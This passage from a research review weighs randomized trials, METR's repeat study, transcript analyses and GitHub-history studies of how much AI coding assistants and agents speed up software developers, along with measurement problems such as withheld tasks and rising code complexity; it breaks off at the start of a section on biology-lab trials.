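| Trial | Participants | Measure | Speedup | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Time | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
| Cui and colleagues, combined | 4,867 company developers | Pull requests | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
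| Microsoft only | 1,746 | Pull requests | 1.27 | 1.02 to 1.53 |
| Accenture only | 320 | Pull requests | 1.18 | 0.81 to 1.55 |
| Third company only | 3,054 | Pull requests | 1.54 | 0.70 to 2.38 |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Time | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 Python programmers | Time | About 1.2 (medians) | Not significant |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Time | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |

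METR's interval lies entirely below those of Peng and colleagues and of the three companies combined, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Google's interval overlaps METR's slightly, but the two results still differ significantly, because the gap between the estimates is about 2.6 times its standard error.

The results of the trials that found gains do not clearly differ from one another. Paradis and colleagues call their 21% gain "significantly smaller" than the 56% in the web server trial and suggest that the gap reflects differences between Google staff and freelancers. But the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The three companies' estimates, which range from 18% to 54%, are also compatible with a single common effect.

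### Why the trials disagree

The largest speedup came from the oldest tool, the Copilot of early 2022, which was far weaker than the Claude models that developers in METR's study used in 2025. Better tools therefore can't account for the pattern, which must be largely due to differences in the people, the tasks and the way researchers measured the work.

One likely reason is that the code had to meet different standards. The freelancers and the Google engineers were done when a set of tests passed. METR's developers had to satisfy the reviewers of a mature project, who also cared about style, documentation and whether the change fitted the rest of the code. An assistant that quickly produces working code saves a lot of time when passing tests is enough, but may save little when the code must also satisfy such reviewers.

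Familiarity with the code also matters. A programmer working in new files, as at Google, has to learn how they work before changing them, and AI can shorten that process. METR's developers already knew their code. But the Trio study shows that unfamiliar material does not guarantee a clear gain, since some participants spent up to 11 of their 35 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The evidence on experience is mixed. Peng and colleagues found larger gains for less experienced programmers, although the result fell just short of significance, and Cui and colleagues found larger gains for junior staff at Microsoft. At Google, the estimated gains were larger for senior engineers, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.706). Seniority is also easy to confuse with familiarity with the code, but a senior engineer can be new to a particular file.

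Assigned tasks allow a clean comparison because everyone does the same thing, but they can't show whether people get more done in their own jobs, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out. Whether tasks were assigned doesn't fully explain why results differ across trials, because the results at the three companies also differ from those in METR's trial, and developers in all of them did their own work.

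Some of that difference may come from counting pull requests instead of timing tasks. In METR's example of the engineer, completed pull requests doubled although the uplift on old tasks was only 33%. Over several months, Microsoft's developers could have shifted towards work that Copilot made easier, which METR's developers could not do because they had chosen their tasks before randomization. Pull requests at Microsoft may also have become smaller.

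In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, with a typical study using five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer that holds in every context.

Whether a trial randomizes people or tasks mainly affects its precision. Google randomized engineers, who took from 4 to 271 minutes, and differences in skill between the two groups add noise. METR randomized tasks and compared those done by the same developer, and its main analysis gives a narrower interval from 16 people than Google's does from 96. But when tasks are randomized, one task can affect the next, a problem Recht raised about METR's trial. Randomizing people avoids this, although colleagues in different groups can still influence one another. Microsoft randomized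 many of its developers by team.

Companies with an interest in the tools were involved in all three trials that found the clearest gains. The web server study had authors from Microsoft and from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells Copilot. MIT Sloan reports that the three companies in the field experiments designed and ran them, while the researchers analysed the data. Google tested its own tools, and Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully eliminate the resulting risk of bias.

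This is a reason for some caution, especially because a company can decline to publish a disappointing trial. But some unwelcome results were published. Cui and colleagues reported the negative estimate from the abandoned Accenture trial, and Shen and Tamkin's unwelcome result came from an Anthropic research programme. A more specific concern is that the freelancers earned more by finishing faster, whereas METR paid by the hour. The freelancers therefore had more reason to accept the first suggestion that passed the tests.

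### What participants thought

Like METR, Peng and colleagues asked developers after the task how much AI had helped. On average, the Copilot users estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35%. Taken literally, that is a speedup of 1.35, well below the measured 2.26. If they meant that the task took 35% less time, the speedup is 1.54, still lower than measured.

This is the opposite of the perception gap in METR's trial. However, both readings of the answer fall inside the measured speedup's very wide interval, so the users may have been right. The group without Copilot also answered 35% on average, after seeing only a one-minute video of the tool. Using Copilot for an hour or so apparently did little to change what people expected, perhaps because each person did the task only once and had nothing to compare it with.

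Other trials asked participants about their experience instead. In the Trio study, people with AI found the tasks easier but were not clearly faster. Students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment preferred agents but said they understood their code less well. *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024) combined a randomized trial at a large software company with three weeks of diaries. Regular use led developers to find AI tools more useful and enjoyable, but did not change how much they trusted the code.

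### A much larger trial

A trial in August 2026 varied several conditions that differ between earlier trials. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomized 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm and expected about 5,000 to attend. Participants worked in two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks. They had no AI, Copilot limited to a small Claude model, or Copilot with a choice of Claude models, including larger ones. In one block they received formal specifications, and in the other they worked out the same requirements by interviewing a colleague who did not program.

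The firm withdrew everyone's usual AI tools without warning, and participants learned their group only when they logged in, so nobody could stay away to avoid working without AI. The researchers also measured experience, coding knowledge and skill with AI beforehand, which should allow a better test of who benefits. The registry entry lists no results yet.

The researchers removed tasks that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt, so the trial leaves out the work on which AI would have saved the most effort. They also gave AI to all the non-programmers and set their score without AI to zero, so the trial cannot show that AI made this group worse. The main outcome is the share of points earned on hidden tests in a fixed time. A doubled score would not necessarily mean that people worked twice as fast, because the extra points might come from problems they could never have solved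 without AI.

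## The repeat trial and the problem of finding people who will work without AI

METR began to repeat its own trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Unlike the employees of the Indian firm, METR's volunteers could avoid being assigned to work without AI, and more of them did so than in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for not trusting them.

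### The results

The second trial had 57 developers, 10 from the original group and 47 new ones, with a median of ten years' experience. They completed more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR again randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

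| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new intervals are consistent with no effect. But each new estimate is a little over two standard errors from the first trial's, so something had probably changed since early 2025. The returning and new developers do not clearly differ.

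Better tools are the obvious explanation for the change, but using different people and projects could also change the result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the first trial on the assumption that true effects vary between populations as much as they do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeats could find anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even if AI had not improved. The returning developers are a better comparison because they took part in both trials, but only 10 of the original 16 came back, and the 19% slowdown is an average over all 16.

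Some online posts presented the 18% as METR's new finding. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a commentary on the trial, warns against doing this. The figure comes from ten people. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD pooled all the developers and found a time saving of 6%.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", while METR's February post calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any increase. In the post, METR based its belief that developers had become faster largely on conversations with participants. That belief is reasonable, but it rests partly on a kind of evidence that METR's first trial gave people reason to distrust.

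### Who and what was missing

METR thinks the measured speedup is probably a lower bound, mainly because of which developers declined to take part. A growing share said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. These developers expect the most from AI, and if they also gain the most, the trial understates the average gain. They probably do, although the first trial does not establish this. Its participants could tell which of their tasks suited AI, but that does not show that enthusiasts gain more than sceptics.

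Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The direction of this error is clearer, because developers do seem to know which tasks AI helps with most.

The lower pay probably made both problems worse. An hourly wage partly compensates people for working slowly. The 18 extra hours on that developer's issue would earn $900 at $50 an hour and $2,700 at $150. Someone who values their free time at $100 an hour would therefore accept the extra work at the old rate and refuse it at the new one. The cut may also have changed what sort of developer signed up, and it is hard to say how that would affect the result.

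Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the draw had ruled out AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Dropping tasks after the draw makes the groups with and without AI differ. Developers presumably drop the tasks that go worst by hand, so the tasks that remain in the group without AI are the easier ones, and working by hand looks faster than it is. Withholding tasks before the draw still leaves the two groups alike, although they represent only part of the developer's work.

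Agents also made the time records less reliable. Suppose an agent works on an issue for 40 minutes, and the developer spends ten of those minutes guiding it and the other 30 on an unrelated job. Recording 40 minutes makes AI look slow, while recording ten is closer to the time the developer spent on the issue but leaves out the effort of switching between jobs. The error can go in either direction. The study's design more clearly understates the benefit of AI, because developers complete one issue at a time. Someone who normally runs agents on three issues at once would lose much of the benefit of working in parallel.

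Differences in quality can also make the estimate too high or too low. Some developers said they wrote different code, or different amounts of tests and documentation, when they had AI. The time saved understates the gain if they used AI to write useful extra tests, and overstates it if they accepted worse code.

METR considers the problems with unfinished tasks, time records and differences in quality less serious than the missing developers and tasks. It says the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias, but that the missing developers may include the most active AI users, who are of most interest.

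### How withheld tasks shrink a speedup

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take 40 hours in total by hand. Six are small changes to familiar code, each taking two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI. The other four are long but routine, such as converting old tests to a new format, and each takes seven hours by hand and one hour with AI.

| Tasks the developer submits | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Speedup |
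|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 15.4 | 2.60 |
| The six small ones and one long one | 19 | 12.4 | 1.53 |
| Only the six small ones | 12 | 11.4 | 1.05 |

AI makes this developer 2.6 times as fast, but if all four long tasks stay out of the trial, the researchers will find a time saving of 5%, even with a fair random draw and exact records. Recruiting a thousand more developers who behave the same way would only narrow the interval around the estimated speedup of 1.05.

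Whether 1.05 is wrong depends on which kind of uplift we want to measure. If the developer would never have spent 28 hours converting tests by hand, the four long tasks are worth doing only because AI makes them faster. The uplift on old tasks is then 1.05, as the trial reports, and the uplift on new tasks is 2.6. Some of the work that METR's developers held back may have been of this kind.

Including the withheld tasks would also be unlikely to raise the measured speedup to the threefold figure that the median respondent reported in METR's survey. Suppose that AI saved 6% of the time on submitted work and would have saved 80% on the rest. If developers had withheld a third of their work, measured by the hours it would take without AI, their overall speedup would be about 1.4. To reach a speedup of 3, they would have had to withhold more than 80% of it, yet at least half of them did not report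 withholding any tasks to avoid doing them without AI. The calculation does not cover developers who refused to take part, whose speedup could be much higher.

### Looking for larger effects in the data

To address the problem, TFD examined how much the effect of AI varied within the data METR did collect. Before random assignment, developers had forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. In a second model, which allowed the effect to differ between developers, the largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%.

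TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing tasks and developers by assuming that they made up half of the total and resembled the ones AI helped most. It gave missing tasks an extra saving of seven percentage points, the difference between 12% and 5%. Averaging the observed and missing tasks gives a saving of about 10% for the whole sample, or between 28% and 29% when starting from the best developer. The midpoint is roughly 20%, a speedup of 1.25.

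TFD did not calculate the uncertainty of these estimates, so the difference between 5% and 12% could be due to chance. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, because it produced a larger difference. The threshold is a poor way to find the tasks that suit AI best, since it picks out long tasks. A ten-hour task that a developer expects to finish in nine hours with AI meets it, but a one-hour task expected to take ten minutes with AI does not.

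TFD stresses that no calculation can correct for tasks nobody recorded, and it does not present 20% as its best guess. Nor is 20% an upper limit, although the assumptions were meant to favour large speedups. Finishing an issue in two hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, which is far outside the range of effects TFD estimated from submitted tasks.

### What a refusal is evidence of

According to the commentary that warned against quoting the 18%, the refusals are more interesting than the estimate and are a sign that developers have come to rely on AI. If people refuse to work without AI because they would get much less done, their refusals are evidence of a large speedup. They are also better evidence than a high number on a questionnaire, because a developer who turned METR down gave up paid work on their own project.

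However, people can also keep using a tool that does not make them faster, as most of the developers did with Cursor after the first trial. Developers' comments to METR the second time could reflect a preference for comfort as well as speed. One who had taken part before was torn about returning because "I really like using AI". Another compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and walking is both slower and more tiring.

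Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reports that many developers say they would choose unlimited access to AI over a 10% raise. An employee who gets no more done with AI could sensibly make that choice if AI makes the job more pleasant. Survey respondents also don't have to give up a real raise when they give this answer.

The size of the saving people expect is some indication of which explanation is right. In the first trial, the ratio of time with AI to time by hand was about 1.6 times what developers had forecast. One developer expected AI to cut a 20-hour issue to two hours. If that forecast were off by the same factor, the issue would take a little over three hours, and AI would still save almost 17. A refusal based on such an expectation is probably evidence of a real gain. Someone who refuses because they expect to save a fifth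 of their time could easily be wrong that AI saves them any.

Refusals also became more common just as METR cut the pay by two thirds. METR attributes the increase mainly to higher expectations of AI, based on its interviews and surveys, and this seems right given how much the tools had improved. But because pay and expectations changed at the same time, the number of refusals can't be used to measure how much more developers valued AI than half a year earlier.

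### Paying more, for less time

METR has proposed, among other things, shorter and more intensive trials, possibly at higher pay. More people would presumably accept a day without AI than months without it. If the 800 tasks took two hours each, restoring the old rate of $150 an hour would have cost about $160,000 more. That is small compared with the $1.9 million that METR (2026) estimates for a randomized trial of AI in biology. In the same post, METR argues that cost is less of a barrier to such trials than people assume.

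The August 2026 trial in India already takes this approach, using employees instead of volunteers. But a few hours is too short for long projects, or for developers to organise their work around several agents, where the gains may be largest.

### Fixing the tasks or randomizing the people

If researchers choose the tasks, developers cannot hold back the ones that suit AI, but the study still needs people to do the tasks without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests reusing tasks that researchers timed people on before AI tools were common, so that a new study only has to recruit the group with AI. It estimates that testing a new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000.

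The best source the post identifies for such timings is the set of tasks METR uses to test AI models. Current models can do these tasks on their own, so they are little help in measuring what a person and an AI achieve together. The comparison would also no longer be randomized, so the people timed years ago may have differed in skill from those hired today.

METR also considers randomizing developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would remove some of the incentive to pick tasks strategically, but even fewer people would volunteer if they might lose AI altogether. This design would also need more participants to detect the same effect.

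People assigned to work without AI may also use it secretly, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its group without AI did this. It has direct evidence for 6%, and infers the other 7% from participants who left the experiment's web page and whose text then grew abruptly. Some people who were offered AI did not use it, so the two groups differed in AI use by only about 70 percentage points instead of 100. Scaling up the difference in results to account for this, as Cui and colleagues did for Copilot, would mean multiplying it by about 1/0.7, or 1.4.

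### Comparing one model with the next

Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI and randomizing which model they get. The LessWrong post recommends this, and METR has since tried it in a pilot published at the end of November 2026, which randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller studies, shows no new trial with a no-AI group between February and mid-November 2026.

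Participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

This is the speedup from replacing one AI model with another. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as working by hand on this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 made them 3 times as fast, the figure would be 5.4. The pilot cannot show which is closer. It also covers only one task, which has a clear numerical score. The LessWrong post warns that AI companies have strong reasons to train their models on work that is easy to check, so trials on such tasks may show larger gains than people get in the rest of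 their jobs.

Researchers could still use a series of these comparisons to track progress from one model to the next, and adding another model takes little extra work once they have recruited participants. Multiplying the results would be risky, however, because people stop doing some tasks by hand as models improve, and a task that was typical for one model may be trivial for its successor.

The same post suggests letting participants choose between doing a task with the latest model for less money and doing it with an older one for more. Their choices would show how much money the better model is worth to them, including any pleasure in using it, but they could still be mistaken about their speed.

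### Estimating the missing comparison from transcripts

Researchers can also study coding agents' session records without changing how people work. METR (2026) tested this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. Amy Deng, who ran the analysis, had one AI model summarise the transcripts. She had another estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful work in them. She divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message to an agent.

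The results ranged from about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another. Deng treats them as soft upper limits on each person's real gain. Transcripts leave out the work people do without AI and include work they would not otherwise have done. In a sample of eight pull requests from one colleague, this extra work made up about 47% of the hours the pull requests were estimated to take by hand. The counting method may also overstate the gain from AI, because someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing may add little or nothing to the recorded time.

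Deng compared the AI model's estimates with 34 made by staff. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were higher. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup over a few days, and every estimate was lower than the figure from their transcripts. Nobody measured how long the work takes without AI, so this gap is not evidence that staff underrated AI.

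The transcripts capture the use of several agents at once, which METR's trials handled badly. The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running on active days, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. That person may have got more done this way, or may have had more low-value tasks that were easy to run side by side. Deng suggests checking the method against a randomized trial, but this would again require people willing to work without AI.

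## Records of real software work before and after AI

Software projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can look for the effect of AI in work that people have already done. Developers don't have to agree to work without AI or time their tasks, which METR found unreliable for developers who run several agents at once. But developers chose for themselves when to start using AI, and their reasons may also affect how much they produce.

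### Comparing adopters with similar projects

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project makes 100 commits a month before its developers adopt a coding tool and 150 afterwards, while similar projects without the tool go from 100 to 120. The project's commits would presumably have grown by 20% anyway, so the tool's estimated effect is a gain of 25% (150/120) instead of 50%.

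This assumes that without the tool, the adopters would have followed the same path as the others, which researchers call parallel trends. If the project was already attracting new contributors and would have reached 140 commits anyway, the tool added only 7%. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, and they can choose the comparison projects carefully. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used each project's age and recent activity to estimate how likely it was to adopt the code editor Cursor. It then compared each adopter with up to three projects that had been about equally likely to adopt Cursor but had not.

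Matching on past activity does not remove the problem of timing, because people often install a new tool just as they begin a burst of work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested for this with two products that do not write code. In the first week after developers began using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers, their commits rose by 413%. Five to seven months later, they were still 23% higher. For GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, the long-run figure was 14%, which the researchers interpret as no effect. A gain of around a fifth in such a study may therefore have little to do with AI. (The Docker group started in 2025, so some of its members were probably using AI as well.)

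Another difficulty is that many developers in the comparison group use AI without leaving a trace. He and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of Cursor compared with whatever other projects were using, which may have included chatbots and Copilot. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. This reduces hidden AI use in the comparison group, but anything else that changed between the two years can affect the result.

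### How much more code adopters produce

He and colleagues found 806 open-source projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 others. Most were small, and at least half had three or fewer contributors. In the first month, commits rose by 55% and the number of lines added nearly quadrupled. After two months the gain had disappeared. Over the whole period, adopters added 29% more lines but made only 2.6% more commits, which is indistinguishable from no change.

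Three of the same researchers then studied agents that submit their own pull requests. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found that commits rose by 36% in 401 projects with no earlier sign of an AI code editor, but by only 3% in 117 projects that had used one. The researchers suggest that the second group had already collected most of the benefit. Another possible explanation is that those projects were much more popular, and popular projects may review changes more strictly. Because the second group is small, its true effect could be anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The study also left out adopters with fewer than ten pull requests by agents, and so missed projects that tried an agent and soon gave up, which probably makes both estimates too high.

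Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions from the code itself. To build the training data, they took functions that people had written, mostly before capable AI tools existed, had one AI model describe each function in English, and had a second model write a new function from the description. Given one human-written and one AI-written function, the classifier ranks them correctly about 96% of the time.

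*Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) compares each developer's output in quarters when they used more AI with their output in quarters when they used less. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions by US developers and raised quarterly contributions by 3.6%. (The 2025 preprint gave 30% and 2.4%.) If all the AI-written functions had been added to what people would have written anyway, output would have risen by about 41%, so most of them evidently replaced code that people would have written by hand. The developers may have spent the time they saved on work that GitHub does not record.

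Experienced developers accounted for the gain, while those early in their careers showed no significant benefit. The classifier's mistakes probably make the estimate too low. It could also be too high, because developers may use more AI when starting new projects, which tend to involve many commits anyway. According to the preprint, the design is not ideal for establishing cause and effect.

Results at companies may differ from those in open-source projects. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that organisations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). The study compared 24 organisations that used the agent with only eight that did not, so a slowdown at one or two of the eight could noticeably increase the estimate. The president of Cursor,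 which sells the agent, welcomed the findings but cautioned that no single measure yet settles how AI affects software engineering.

Cursor later worked with Sarkar to study 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi describes the study for Cursor in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*. Demirer and colleagues report its main result, which is that weekly messages to agents rose 44% after stronger models came out in late 2025, mostly for more complex tasks. This shows that people made more use of the agents, which Cursor sells, but it doesn't show how much more they accomplished.

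The largest estimates come from Demirer and colleagues, who followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They distinguish agents that work under a developer's supervision from agents that take an assignment and produce a finished pull request on their own. Supervised agents had raised commits by 109% five to seven months after adoption. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The later growth therefore seems to come more from better models than from practice.

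The 109% figure averages each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 40. Commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Weighting the four groups by their earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits.

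This is still far above the estimate of He and colleagues. The tools were newer, and the comparison group used less AI. Following people instead of projects also matters, because a developer who starts three new projects with an agent makes more commits without adding any to the old one. None of these studies measured hours, so a developer who enjoys using an agent and spends every evening on it would make more commits without working any faster.

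### Quality, upkeep and review

He and colleagues checked each project's code with a program that flags possible bugs, security problems and poor style. After a project adopted Cursor, warnings rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Unlike the gain in speed, these increases lasted. Both measures normally rise as a project grows. Using a second model that tracked size from month to month, the researchers found no effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. The extra warnings therefore seem to come mainly from the projects having more code, while the code itself became somewhat more complicated.

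The researchers also found that projects slowed down after their code became more complex. They write that doubling complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by 64.5%, but this appears to be an arithmetic slip. Their coefficient is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, and 2^−0.718 is 0.61, a fall of 39%. By the same calculation, the measured 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, too little to cancel an earlier severalfold gain.

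Developers probably also lost interest in Cursor. Output remained higher in months when they were still editing Cursor's configuration files. This is weak evidence, because editing such a file is itself a commit, so the project was already active in those months.

Agarwal and colleagues found similar increases with agents. Complexity rose by 35% in projects new to AI and by 43% in those that had already used an AI editor. In the second group, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request, so agents may not have caused all of the later increase. It is also unclear how much complexity matters if an agent, rather than a person, will read and change the code.

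LeadDev reports that Sarkar's study found no significant increase in how often companies reversed recent changes. This is reassuring about code that breaks immediately, but it does not contradict the findings on complexity, because complex code may cause trouble only when somebody has to change it a year later.

More code also means more to review. Dubach cites June 2025 figures on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their pull requests were 154% larger. Together, these figures imply about five times as much code, but the teams completed only 21% more tasks. Reviews took 91% longer, and bugs rose by 9%. Faros has an interest in showing that companies need to measure such things, and teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways. Still, the gap between the increases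 in code and completed tasks is much larger than the 2025 trial suggests wordier code alone would produce.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured the same people's output at six stages. A release is a version of the software that a project publishes for others to use.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
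| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up effects from developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group showed a 17-fold increase. The release figures cover only the small minority of developers who had published a release in the eleven weeks before adoption. Among them, Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex showed almost no change. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied some of the data, but the results do not favor its agent.

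The researchers explain the shrinking effect by the human work needed at each stage. Somebody has to turn code into a coherent change, review it and decide when to publish it. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people put the same effort into the next, their model multiplies the next stage's output by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives, and ρ reflects how well extra material can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, and a ρ that low means extra material is a poor replacement. Autocomplete multiplied lines by 3.28. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and 1.09 times as many releases, fairly close to the measured 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10.

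With the same values, the formula gives an increase in releases of only about 9.5% even for unlimited code, barely more than the 9% it gives for autocomplete. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, presumably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The formula also doesn't account for developers using the time they save on coding to do more reviewing. The limit therefore applies to AI that only writes code, and it should rise as agents take over more of the remaining work.

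The model is a simplification with two adjustable numbers, and some of the pattern may have another cause. If AI code is wordier, the increase in lines overstates the gain at the first stage and makes the later drop look steeper. But wordiness cannot explain why pull requests rose so much more than releases. The effects of Docker and GitHub Pro also shrank somewhat from stage to stage, although they were much smaller throughout.

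Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people were using more new software. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But total use of each month's new releases during their first three months did not increase in any of these stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

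Many of the additional apps may not be very good. Good apps could also go unnoticed, because people's attention and the space at the top of search results do not grow with the number of apps. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable too.

### What people still do when an agent writes the code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes how people divided work with Claude Code in about 400,000 interactive sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model identified the important decisions in each transcript and classified them by who had made them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. In a typical session, the person gave about four instructions, and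 Claude took an average of ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file or running a command.

This fits the idea that human work limits the final output, because people still choose the task and the approach. Their knowledge of the subject also matters. Sessions by apparent novices ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in type of work and estimated value, but the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so it may have rated people as more expert partly because their session went well.

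The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. Claude may have been making fewer mistakes, but the share would also have fallen this much if people had done the same amount of fixing and 74% more work overall. People were also using Claude for a wider range of work, since the share of sessions spent on data analysis and writing doubled to about 20%.

Anthropic estimates that the average session's value rose by 27%, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. A freelancer's price reflects how much labour a job would take, so the estimate can be high even for a tool that nobody would have paid to have built. Uplift on new tasks has the same weakness. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, says it cannot see whether people later use the code or discard it. It also left out sessions that run without a person, which are a substantial part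 of the total.

### What GitHub's totals count

Activity on GitHub has grown far faster than any of these estimates of useful output. In the year to September 2026, developers and agents sent code to the site 17.9 billion times and merged 1.3 billion pull requests, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. By these figures, pull requests not credited to agents also grew, from about 90 million to perhaps 160 million a month. Agents probably wrote some of these too, since developers often submit AI code under their own names.

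The figures for GitHub commits are inconsistent. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, who in April gave totals of one billion for 2025 and 275 million a week in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* gives a later figure of 7.4 billion a month, six times as many as a year before. That would mean more than 1.2 billion commits in one month of 2025, which exceeds the total he gave for the whole year. GitHub must have counted different things, so combining the two sources would not give a valid growth rate.

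The chief operating officer also said that GitHub Actions, which many projects use to test and build their software automatically, ran for 2.1 billion minutes a week in April, about twice the one billion in 2025. By his figures, weekly commits had grown about 14-fold. Testing should have grown much more if most of the new commits had gone to projects that test every change. Many were probably tiny changes or belonged to projects without automatic tests, where an agent may save its work every few minutes and nobody else runs the result.

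A better measure would count work that people wanted before the AI produced it. A company could list the features its users had already requested and the faults they had reported, and count how many its developers had resolved six months later without having to reopen or rewrite them. Dividing that number by all the hours people had spent, including reviews and repairs, would give output per hour. Splitting a change into ten commits or building an app that nobody uses would not raise this figure. The measure would still miss valuable work that nobody had requested, so the company would also need to record how much people used the new software it had built.

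## Head-to-head tests and trials in research work

Code repositories record only part of what researchers do. A researcher can spend a week reading, abandon two ideas and run a failed experiment without making a commit. Randomized trials could measure such work directly, but they are much rarer for research than for programming. Two large ones published in 2026 counted completed laboratory tasks and revised papers, but neither was designed to measure how much faster researchers work. AI companies and evaluators more often run head-to-head tests, in which an AI system and a person attempt the same task.

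### Beginners in a biology laboratory

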